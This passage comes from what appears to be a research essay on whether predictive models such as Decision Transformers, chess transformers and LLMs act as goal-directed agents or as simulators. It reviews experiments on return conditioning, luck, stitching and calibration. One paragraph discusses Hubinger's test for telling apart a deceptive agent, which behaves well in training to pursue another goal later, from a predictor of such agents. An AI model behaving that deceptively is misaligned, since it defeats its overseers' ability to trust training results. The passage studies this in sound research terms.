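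Karvonen (2024) ran something close to this test in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. The trajectory model was a 50-million-parameter transformer that Karvonen trained on 16 million human chess games, written as strings of characters. It won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only 16.7% when each game began with twenty random moves.

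Some of that drop might be due to the strange positions that random moves produce. To test whether the network was also playing worse because the opening looked like weak play, Karvonen took its average internal state in games between strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's state during play. This raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% after random openings, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games. The intervention therefore recovered about half of the drop, which suggests that the network had inferred weak players from the opening and was predicting more weak play. The other half may be due to unfamiliar positions or the crudeness of the intervention.

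In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner version of the test, in which earlier mistakes don't make the next step harder. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experimenters then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

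The models were less accurate at turn 100 when more errors had been inserted into the history. Larger models handled long error-free histories better, but they were no better at handling errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, got worse after one with errors. All of them would count as predictors under Hubinger's test, at least on this task.

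The exception was Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, when it wrote out its thinking before each answer. Its accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have led these models to prioritize success at the task over continuing the text. Or the models may have ignored their earlier answers, because their earlier thinking was no longer in context and their new thinking didn't refer back to those answers. In that case they would pass the test whether or not they had a goal. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in models without thinking, so this second explanation can't be dismissed.

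Failing the test isn't conclusive either. A sensible agent might take a page of wrong answers as a sign that the user wants wrong answers. Hubinger raises a similar problem with a related test, in which the experimenter tells the model what most helpful AI systems do. A predictor of helpful systems should shift towards that behaviour, but so should an agent that is trying to be helpful, because what other helpful agents do is evidence about what helps. The predictor should shift more, so the test is better at ranking several models than at classifying one. It also works only if the model treats the experimenter's claim as true.

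Hubinger's hardest case is distinguishing a deceptive agent, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later, from a predictor of such agents. Suppose that 99% of deceptive agents would recognise a certain trap and 1% would fall for it. A single agent will probably be one of the 99%, and will then recognise the trap every time it is run. The predictor's outputs reflect the whole population, so about one sample in a hundred should show an agent falling for the trap. With 300 independent samples from the predictor, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

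**Reversing the prompt.** A user can ask for a low return instead of a high one, or for a novice instead of an expert. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examined what happens inside a network when the prompt changes this way. It used Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings, and selected more than a million positions where the model chose a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

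Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, with almost no difference between ratings. They then retrained only the network's last layer, which converts the internal state into a move, to choose the best move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating group from 14.4% to 82.8%.

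The weak player's network therefore still held most of the information it needed to play well. We would expect this from Janus's account of the bad exam answer, in which the lack of skill belongs to the simulated player. This doesn't show that Maia-2 finds the best move and then rejects it, because the new last layer learned during retraining how to extract the best move from the internal state.

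Maia-2's weak play when prompted for it does not rule out a preference for winning either. Its training penalised strong moves wherever weak players had made weak ones, so even a network that preferred winning would have had to learn to play weakly on request. The same applies to a model that performs poorly when given a low target return, if its training data include many poor runs. Reversing the prompt is more informative when the reversed request is unlike anything in the training data.

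**One goal across prompts.** This test checks for an attractor, meaning an outcome that a network keeps steering towards whatever the prompt. *Agency from a causal perspective* calls this kind of consistency *coherence*, defined as how similar a system's goal is from one decision to another. It identifies the goal by the changes to which the system adapts. For example, a model that changes its answers to suit each user's politics gives inconsistent answers, but it may have the constant goal of pleasing the user.

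Most people who appear in text want to stay alive, so a simulator will produce many characters who want the same, and this is no evidence that the network itself has a goal. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to find an aim that appears more often than the training data and prompts can explain. Tests for reward-seeking in models trained by reinforcement learning look for one such aim. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes using models' internal representations to measure how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate and how long they persist with a goal.

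### Measurements on language models

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that the user has given it. MEG can't answer this, because a clumsy system that tries hard gets a low score. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

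where $R_\pi$ is the return the model gets, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random choices, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the return it would get by making full use of its abilities. If random choices build a tower of 15 cm on average, full effort would build one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

The difficult part is estimating what full effort would achieve. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones, tested the model on each separately, and simulated 10,000 runs of a system that combined these abilities without loss. The tasks involved three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure any block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.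 In a third, it also had to build the towers, and at each step there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these demands.

The experiment covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the experiment couldn't rule out a perfect score for either. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so.

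The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability. Conversation length didn't fully explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps in one long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves.

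Everitt and colleagues note that the shortfall may come from training the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A simulator of ordinary people might also stop measuring early, because ordinary people do. We can't tell from the score which explanation is right. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out simulation, since a faithful simulation of a very diligent assistant would get one. The tested models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and the experimenters left out thinking models, which often made up the environment's replies.

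In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a thinking model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its internal representations. The model had to move to a marked goal through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with the whole grid written out in its prompt. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance, so it was adapting its route to the layout rather than repeating habitual moves. This is fairly good evidence that it was goal-directed, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, towards the goal in its prompt.

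The model also picked up keys it didn't need. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit learned from the training data was diverting the model from the goal in the prompt, much as a predictor trained on one expert would keep the expert's pointless habits.

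To see how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal state. The reconstruction was blurry, with about 75% of squares correct at best, but it put the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstruction, so the reconstruction is at best a rough guide to what the model was using.

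A goal in the strongest sense must cause the system's choices, so Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by editing its internal state. They copied the state from a run in which the model or the goal was on a different square into the original run. Copying a single layer had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they copied every layer, either at the part of the prompt that described the grid or just before the answer. Copying every layer at the grid's description is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and copying them just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer, so neither edit isolates a goal inside the network.

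## Asking for a high return: copying, selecting or optimising

When given a high target return, a Decision Transformer often gets a higher return than the average run in its training data. It might be *selecting*, copying only the demonstrators whose runs ended with the requested return. Or it might be *optimising*, choosing actions for the return they are likely to bring, even where no demonstrator did as well. The copying and simulation hypotheses both predict selection. Optimisation would make the system goal-directed towards reward.

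### What the model computes

Take all the demonstrators who reached some state $s$. We can calculate the share of them who took action $a$ and went on to earn the return $\hat R$ in two ways. We can start with the share who took the action and multiply by how often it led to that return. Or we can start with the share who earned the return and multiply by how many of those players had taken the action. The two results must be equal:

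$$p(a\mid s)\;p(\hat R\mid s,a)\;=\;p(\hat R\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,\hat R)$$

Dividing by $p(\hat R\mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule with its constant written out:

$$p(a\mid s,\hat R)\;=\;p(a\mid s)\;\frac{p(\hat R\mid s,a)}{p(\hat R\mid s)}$$

The left-hand side is what a Decision Transformer would output if it had unlimited data and made no errors. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues start their analysis from this equation in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022).

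According to the equation, the model multiplies the demonstrators' usual probability of each action by a ratio. The ratio is above one if the requested return followed that action more often than it followed the state in general. On square b1 of the nine-square board, a request for 7 multiplies the probability of "right" by about 3.3 and that of "up" by about 2.2. "Up" is still more likely, because the players had chosen it three times as often.

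A program that maximised expected return would always move right, because the average return is 7 after moving right, 5.7 after moving up and 1 after moving left. Return conditioning instead weights each action by how often the demonstrators chose it, so a popular action can get more probability than a better one, and an action that nobody tried gets none. It also weights each action by how often it led to the requested return, not by its average return. If the requested return is 7 and two actions each led to 7 half the time, this second weight is the same for both, even if one led to 6 the rest of the time and the other led to a very low return.

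None of this does harm on the board, because the piece earns 7 from b1 whichever way it goes. If it moves up to b2, the target becomes 8. The only recorded players who earned 8 from there went straight to c3, so asking for 8 excludes the player who wandered. The procedure works like picking out the successful games and replaying them.

### Random data and good data

Janus cited Decision Transformers as the best proof that a predictor can outperform its demonstrators, saying the models had reached state-of-the-art results after training on random play. That claim conflates two experiments by Chen and colleagues, and Janus later accepted a correction.

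In their toy experiment with random data, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a graph of 20 nodes, with a penalty of 1 for each step spent away from a goal node. A transformer trained on these walks produced paths to the goal that were nearly as short as possible. This is an improvement on the average random walk, but the small graph makes it easy. A random walk that is three steps from the goal will sometimes take the right three steps, so the data contain many short optimal stretches for the model to pick out.

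The benchmark results came from simulated walking robots, and the demonstrators were programs with some skill. "Medium" data come from a partly trained program, "medium-replay" data from everything a program did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a medium program and an expert one. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert program scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across nine such datasets in 2021, while behaviour cloning averaged 46.4.

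Emmons and colleagues later ran the Decision Transformer on random data from the same robots. They also carefully tuned several rival methods, including filtered cloning, which imitates only the 10% of runs with the highest returns. Conservative Q-Learning is an offline method that estimates the return each action leads to, with deliberately low estimates for actions the data don't cover. The average scores below use Chen and colleagues' own figures for the Decision Transformer, except on the random data.

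| Training data | Cloning all runs | Cloning the best tenth | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 99.1 |

On random data, adding a target return to plain cloning raised the score by one point. A robot that applies random forces to its joints almost never takes a proper stride, so there are no good runs to ask for. No method did well on this data, although Conservative Q-Learning scored 18.6 on one of the three robots, where the Decision Transformer scored 2.2.

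The gains in the other rows are largest where the data are most varied. On replay data, which contain a learner's clumsy early attempts along with its later ones, the Decision Transformer more than doubled the score of cloning. It gained less than five points on medium data, which come from a single program of steady quality. We would expect this pattern from selection, because it needs a range of runs to choose from.

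Cloning only the best tenth of the demonstrations works almost as well as the Decision Transformer, averaging 74.0 against 74.7 over the nine datasets that Chen and colleagues used. Emmons and colleagues looked more closely at one of their own return-conditioned networks and found that it could reproduce the medium program or the expert but nothing in between. They concluded that it was in effect mimicking a subset of the demonstrations without being told which ones.

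Filtering discards nine tenths of the data, while return conditioning trains on all of it. This difference could matter elsewhere, because a network can still learn from a poor run how the robot's legs respond. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better when low-return runs contain this kind of useful information. But the network then has to learn how to behave at every level of return, which may take a larger network than learning only to behave well.

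### When a request for the best return succeeds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. Suppose a run lasts $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded runs earned the target.
- At each step, the world departs from a fixed, predictable rule with probability at most $\epsilon$.
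- The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

If the model has also learned the conditional probabilities perfectly, then

$$\text{target}-\text{average return}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the policy gets exactly the return the user asked for. If that is the best possible return, the policy is optimal. This holds however small $\alpha$ is, so even random walkers can serve as demonstrators if there are enough of them, as the graph experiment suggests.

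Even a little randomness quickly weakens the guarantee. For runs of ten steps and a target that a tenth of the records reached, the average return can fall short by at most 1.2 points if an unexpected outcome occurs once in a thousand steps. If one occurs once in a hundred steps, the limit rises to 12 points, which guarantees nothing because no run can earn more than 10.

In a deterministic environment, the first condition means that some recorded run already achieved the target from each starting state. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model can find and repeat the best runs in its data, but not that it will find anything better.

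Methods that estimate the value of actions need neither a predictable world nor a user who knows the right target, but they are often unstable with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared these methods with return-conditioned ones on a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. With 25 human demonstrations, the return-conditioned methods beat one of the two value-based methods, and the Decision Transformer beat both. With 5,000 demonstrations from an expert program, the value-based methods improved.

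### Asking for luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a single choice that shows what goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. A player can take a safe action or gamble. With their $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while the gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the demonstrators chose the safe action and half gambled.

A user who wants the best result asks for 1, the highest return in the records. The safe action never returns 1, so by Bayes' rule its probability is 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0, and the gamble's is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The model therefore always gambles and gets an average return of 0.1, when the safe action would have given it 0.9.

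Out of 1,000 such records, 500 show the safe action, 450 a lost gamble and 50 a won gamble. Asking for a return of 1 selects only the 50 won gambles, so gambling works in every selected record. More records will not correct this bias, because the proportions stay the same.

The model also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, which checks whether a system adapts its behaviour when its actions have different effects. An agent pursuing reward would gamble here only if the chance of winning rose above 0.9. The return-conditioned model gambles whether the chance is 1% or 99%, because the safe action never yields a return of exactly 1. It would still do so after retraining on records with the new odds.

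Another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples counts against the idea that the model has the goal of getting exactly the return in its input. Suppose one action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other does so with probability 0.1, but only a tenth of the demonstrators chose the better one. When the user requests 1, the model weights each action by how often demonstrators chose it multiplied by its probability of returning 1. The weights are equal, at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the better action and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the worse one, so the model chooses each half the time. This gives it a 50% chance of getting the requested return, when always choosing the better action would give it 90%. If the user requests 0, the only other return in the records, the model chooses the worse action almost every time. No available request produces good play, because the model starts from what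 the demonstrators usually did.

### The target as false evidence

The gambling error comes from treating a requested return as evidence. During training, the number in front of a state is the return from a finished run, so a return of 1 is evidence that the player gambled and equally good evidence that the gamble paid off. At test time, the number is the return the user wants, which is evidence of neither. The model still predicts that the player will gamble, which would be a good choice if the gamble were also sure to pay off.

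*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes such a model as predicting what it typically does next "if I assume the desired outcome will happen". Assuming the outcome changes the apparent odds. A gamble that wins with probability 0.1 in the real game wins with probability 1 among the records with a return of 1. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could have produced those selected records in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as the work of an expert. A base model would make a similar mistake if asked to continue the diary of a person who got rich in a week. It might well describe buying a lottery ticket, which is a sensible prediction but terrible advice for someone who wants to get rich.

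Return conditioning differs from evidential decision theory, although the two are easy to confuse. Evidential decision theory is a view in philosophy on which the best action is the one that would be the best news. To apply it, we infer the expected return from each action, whereas in return conditioning we infer the action from the return. An evidential decision theorist would take the safe action here, because learning that a player took it leads us to expect 0.9, while learning that a player gambled leads us to expect 0.1. The error in return conditioning can also arise when the demonstrators knew nothing that the model can't see. Such hidden knowledge can mislead a predictor in a different way.

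Paster and colleagues tested the problem on a gambling game with three actions, each of which the demonstrators chose a third of the time. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. Conditioned on a return of 1, a perfect predictor takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. A trained Decision Transformer averaged at most −0.02 with any target return, while Conservative Q-Learning achieved the maximum average of 1.

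They got a similar result in a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The data came from a mixture of random play and an expert program, and a game counted as a win if it produced a 128 tile. At its best, the Decision Transformer won 57% of its games. It performed about as well when trained on 5% of the five million steps as on all of them.

Most of the standard tests don't expose this weakness. The walking robots are predictable, and Atari games nearly so, which means that a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. A return-conditioned model can therefore score well on these tests even if it would confuse skill with luck where outcomes depend more on chance.

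### Taking luck out of the target

If the problem is that a return reveals how chance events turned out, we could condition on something that doesn't. Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run achieved it gives no information about the run's chance events beyond what the player's actions already show. The return of a won gamble fails this condition, but "the player gambled" and "the player gambled, which pays 0.1 on average" both satisfy it.

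Their method, ESPER, turns this into a three-stage training procedure. First, one network learns to sort the recorded runs into clusters that help a second network predict the player's actions, but give a third network as little help as possible in predicting what the environment does. The clusters should therefore reflect how people played and not how lucky they were. Next, ESPER calculates the average return of each cluster. Finally, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy, using these averages in place of the actual returns.

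In the example with the safe 0.9, the safe players would form one cluster with an average of 0.9, and all the gamblers, lucky or not, would form another with an average of 0.1. The highest target a user could ask for would then be 0.9, which would produce the safe action. ESPER scored a perfect 1 on the gambling game and won 81% of its games of 2048, against 70% for Conservative Q-Learning. It requires a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and because its networks compete during training, the training is sensitive to its settings.

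Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, start from a more extreme gamble, with a sure 10 on one side and a 1% chance of 100 on the other. A request for 100 leads to an average return of 1. Their method gives each recorded run a learned label that summarises its future, and penalises any information in the label about rewards or next states that the player's history and action don't already provide. In mathematical terms, they require

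$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid \text{history},a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid \text{history},a_t)=0$$

where $z$ is the label and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under these conditions, and with perfect training, they prove that the return the method predicts for a label equals the return the policy will actually get on average.

A user can't choose a label by hand, since it is only a list of learned numbers. Yang and colleagues therefore sample many labels, estimate the average return for each with a separate *value function*, and give the policy the label with the highest estimate. On the choice between two uncertain actions where no target return works, this method scored close to the best possible, while ordinary return conditioning and cloning the winning runs both chose each action equally often. They also tested it on a frozen lake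 where a walker sometimes slips sideways. When 70% of the demonstrators' moves were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, but the new method still did reasonably well.

Both remedies work by restoring the expected return, which the original formula leaves out. They also make it clearer where any optimising happens. The policy network still predicts what a certain kind of player does. Outside the network, a user chooses the best kind of player by asking ESPER for the highest average, or Yang and colleagues' program chooses it by ranking the labels. The Trajectory Transformer similarly uses a beam search to select among its network's predictions.

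### Joining parts of different runs

Removing luck does not let a model combine what different demonstrators did. Yang and colleagues say their method doesn't provide *stitching*, which means joining good parts of several recorded runs into a run better than any of them.

Suppose the records of the nine-square board contain two kinds of run. Some players start on a1, go right and up to b2, and then move back and forth between b2 and a2 until the game ends. Others start on b2 and go straight to c3, earning 8. Nobody has gone from a1 to c3, but the two kinds of run together include every move needed to do it.

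A value-based method finds the route by *dynamic programming*, which works out the value of each square from the values of the squares next to it. The second group shows that b2 is worth 8. Moving up from b1 to b2 loses a point, so b1 is worth 7. Moving right from a1 to b1 loses another, so a1 is worth 6. The method therefore calculates that a player on a1 can earn 6, even though no player there ever has.

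With return conditioning, no record matches a request for 6 from a1, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A trained network will still output something. If it falls back on what players usually do from a1, the piece will go right and up and arrive on b2 with a target of 8. From there, a network that sees only the present square will copy the second group and reach c3. A Decision Transformer also sees that the piece came from a1, and every recorded player with that history moved away from the goal.

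Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with a point moving around a plane with a wall in it. The simple network without memory did nearly as well as the value-based methods, and the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added a third group of runs, which set out from the same starting place in the wrong direction, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by defaulting to the demonstrators' usual behaviour, which happened to lead somewhere useful, and the target return had not caused any stitching.

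Even when a perfect run is possible, it may be too rare to appear in the records. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which involves no luck, a player chooses between two corridors. In the good one, the right action earns 1 point at each step, but the demonstrators take it only one time in ten. In the poor one, the right action earns half a point, and they take it half the time. After a single wrong action in either corridor, the player earns nothing more.

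Earning at least 3 points in the good corridor takes three correct actions in a row, which a demonstrator manages one time in a thousand. In the poor corridor it takes six, but demonstrators manage that one time in 64. A request for 3 points therefore usually sends the model into the poor corridor, because most demonstrators who earned 3 points were there. The model favours the good corridor only when the requested return is more than the poor one can yield, which is about half a point for each step of the game. In a game of 20 steps, at most one record in ten billion would show such a return, and the number of records needed to find one grows exponentially with the length of the game. A value-based method, by contrast, needs only a few examples of each action.

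The same thing happened with the moving point when Brandfonbrener and colleagues surrounded the goal with a ring of negative reward. The demonstrators wandered at random, so those who found the goal usually lost more reward in the ring than they gained at the goal. None of the return-conditioned models achieved a positive return, though the better of the value-based methods did. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, return conditioning worked well, because runs that headed towards the goal now had higher returns.

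Emmons and colleagues found that performance depends heavily on what the model is conditioned on. They tested models on a set of mazes in which a four-legged robot has to reach a particular place, and most recorded runs fail. The Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. A simple network given the goal's location instead of a return averaged 53.5, slightly above Conservative Q-Learning's best published result of 50.6. They suggest that a location gives the network spatial information, which helps it generalise from one part of the maze to another. However, conditioning on a location requires someone to know where the goal is, and a record of rewards alone doesn't include that information.

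These mazes are weaker evidence of stitching than they seem. Cloning only the successful runs averaged 41.4, so the data must contain a fair number of complete solutions. In the medium and large mazes, this cloning scored between 28 and 42, while the Decision Transformer scored at most 1. Asking the Decision Transformer for success should have selected those same successful runs. The trained network failed to do even that, so its behaviour fell well short of what Bayes' rule predicts for an ideal network.

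### How models outdo their demonstrators

The clearest large-scale success for return conditioning came in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), which trained a single model to play 41 Atari games from records of expert and non-expert players. The model scored higher than was typical in its data, which was about human level. An offline value-based method trained separately on each game still scored higher than the model.

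To get expert play from mixed data, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* had to change the standard method, in which a user supplies a target return. Its model predicts which returns are likely from the present position. A program then reweights that prediction to favour high returns, samples a return from it, and has the model predict an action consistent with that return. Chen and colleagues had used a similar method in their graph example.

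From b1, three players in ten earned 7, one earned 3 and six earned 1. If the program multiplies each probability by $e^{\hat R}$, the chance of drawing a 7 rises from 30% to about 99%. The program can't draw an 8, because nobody ever earned one from b1, so the model isn't conditioned on an impossible return. The preference for a high return comes from the multiplication, which the engineers wrote, and the network only forecasts.

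Tilting doesn't solve the problem of luck. If the program uses weights of $e^{10\hat R}$ when choosing between a certain return of 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, it will draw a return of 1 about a fifth of the time, and each time it will gamble. This has little effect on scores in Atari games, which involve little chance.

A model can also exceed its demonstrators without being given a target return. In *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a transformer trained on chess games between players rated at most 1,000 played at about 1,500. The improvement came from sampling at a low *temperature*, which raises each predicted probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results, so the model picks the most likely move more often.

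This works because different players make different mistakes. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones, a cloned policy plays the best move 40% of the time. Squaring the probabilities raises this to 73%, and at a temperature close to zero the model plays it every time. The result resembles a majority vote among the players, which can produce better play than any of them. If the players share a mistake, the vote makes play worse. On b1, where six players in ten moved left, a model at low temperature would move left every time. Zhang and colleagues found no such gain for a model trained on players rated up to 1,500, and attributed this to a lack of diversity in the data.

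Janus was therefore right that predictors can outperform the agents they learned from, though for less dramatic reasons than the claim about random data implied. A model that selects the best runs will beat the average run, and one that averages out scattered errors can beat every individual player. Neither method requires working out which actions have the best consequences.

Engineers who want that ability usually add a value estimate. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata et al., 2022) uses dynamic programming to correct the returns in the records before training. On the board with two groups of players, those who started on a1 all ended with poor returns. The correction relabels their first move with a return-to-go of 6, because it leads towards b2, which the other group showed to be valuable. Moving from b2 back to a2 also gets a label of 6, while moving on towards c3 keeps its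 label of 8. A model trained on these labels can follow the first group to b2 and the second group from there to the corner. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (2025) instead uses a value function during training to give more weight to actions that turn out better than average.

Systems like these rely on a value estimate, which return conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary. The Q-learning Decision Transformer still only predicts which action goes with a given label, but the labels are now estimates of how good each action is, including in combinations that no demonstrator tried. If an engineer changed the rewards and ran both stages again, the recommended route would change. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, that makes the training process goal-directed towards reward, but it leaves open whether the finished network is also goal-directed.

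## How a trained model uses the return it is asked for

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal return-conditioned network would use its target. A real network may depend only weakly on the target, or learn to ignore it. An experimenter can test this by requesting many different returns and plotting the return the model achieves against the return requested. The model is *calibrated* if the two match.

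### What the graph can show

The ten recorded players on b1 earned 7, 3 or 1 from there, and 3 on average. A faithful simulator would earn 7 when asked for 7, and would double back and earn 1 when asked for 1. A reward maximiser would earn 7 whatever return it was asked for, so its graph would be a flat line at 7. A model that ignored its target would play like a recorded player picked at random, so its average return would be a flat line at 3.

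A diagonal on the graph of achieved against requested return doesn't distinguish a simulator from an agent that tries to deliver exactly the return the user requests, since both would earn a low return when asked for one. Points off the diagonal don't rule out simulation either. If no demonstrator earned the requested return, the model has no one to simulate, and where outcomes depend on luck, even a perfect predictor misses the requested return. The most informative part of the graph is therefore the range of returns that demonstrators earned.

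### Early claims and later measurements

In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried. The two matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. For the robots they used medium-replay data, which cover many levels of skill.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, repeated the measurement on more kinds of data. They left out the highest and lowest 5% of recorded returns, rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 100, and requested seven evenly spaced values. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the Decision Transformer missed the requested return by an average of 7.2 points after training on medium-replay data and 36.9 after training on the more uniform medium data. A model that always scored 50, whatever the target, would have missed by 28.6.

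Part of the problem is that returns in the medium dataset cluster in a narrow range, so there are few examples of running at other return levels. When Tanaka and colleagues redesigned the network so that every action had to use the target return, the error on this dataset barely changed, at 36.3.

In other cases the network caused the failure. A four-legged robot, controlled by a Decision Transformer trained on replay data, kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had reached the return the user asked for. A transformer combines information from its tokens using weights that add up to one, and this one gave the targets very little weight. A redesigned network cut the error from 23.2 to 3.5, so the replay data did contain the information needed to follow the target, and the standard network did not use it.

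Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range. They requested returns in steps of 100 points, from −280 to 12,135 for HalfCheetah, and ran the robot 30 times at each target. The Decision Transformer's returns hardly changed. After training on medium data, its root-mean-square error was 29.2 on a scale where an expert program scores 100.

For comparison, a model that scored 43 whatever return was requested, as plain cloning does on this dataset, would have an error of about 29.7. A model that achieved every requested return up to 43 exactly, and scored 43 on higher requests, would have an error of about 24.8. Most of the error therefore comes from requests far above what the demonstrators earned, which a simulator couldn't be expected to meet. But the Decision Transformer's error is much closer to the first model's.

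### Why pushing for value flattens the response

Several newer methods add a value function and train the network to prefer actions with high estimated values. Yang and Zhang compared two of them, QT and QCS, with the Decision Transformer and their own method, Q-ALIGN DT. The figures are averages over nine datasets from three simulated robots.

| Method | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
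| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS earn more than the Decision Transformer but follow requests less closely. QT's training loss explains why. For a recorded action $a$ in state $s$, from a run with return-to-go $R$, the loss is

$$\|\pi(s,R)-a\|^2-\eta\,Q(s,\pi(s,R))$$

where $\pi(s,R)$ is the network's action, $Q$ is the value function and $\eta$ sets how much value counts. The first term rewards predicting what the demonstrator did. The second rewards any action with a high estimated value, whatever return the input requests.

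The two terms mostly agree for high requests but conflict for low ones. On b1, the players who finished with 1 had moved left, while moving right was worth 7. If $\eta$ is large enough, the network learns to move right even when the user asks for 1. On one Walker dataset, QT's calibration error was 63.7, about the same as that of a model that scored 107 at every request. This is close to the behaviour of a maximiser, which scores high whatever the request.

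When the Decision Transformer is trained on medium data, the return it achieves stays at the level of its demonstrators as the requested return changes. So the network trained only to predict doesn't behave like a maximiser that also accepts requests. Engineers got something closer to a maximiser by adding a value term, which made the model less responsive to the requested return.

Q-ALIGN DT instead uses the value function to check that a higher target leads to a higher-valued action. During training, it shifts the targets in the input up or down by a random amount and compares the network's new action with its old one. If the target went up but the estimated value of the action went down, or the reverse, the loss includes a penalty equal to the difference in value. Otherwise there is no penalty. The value function therefore ranks actions without always pushing the network towards the best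 one. When Yang and Zhang also rewarded the network for widening value gaps that were already in the right order, a hopping robot's score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 and a walking robot's from 95.1 to 14.3.

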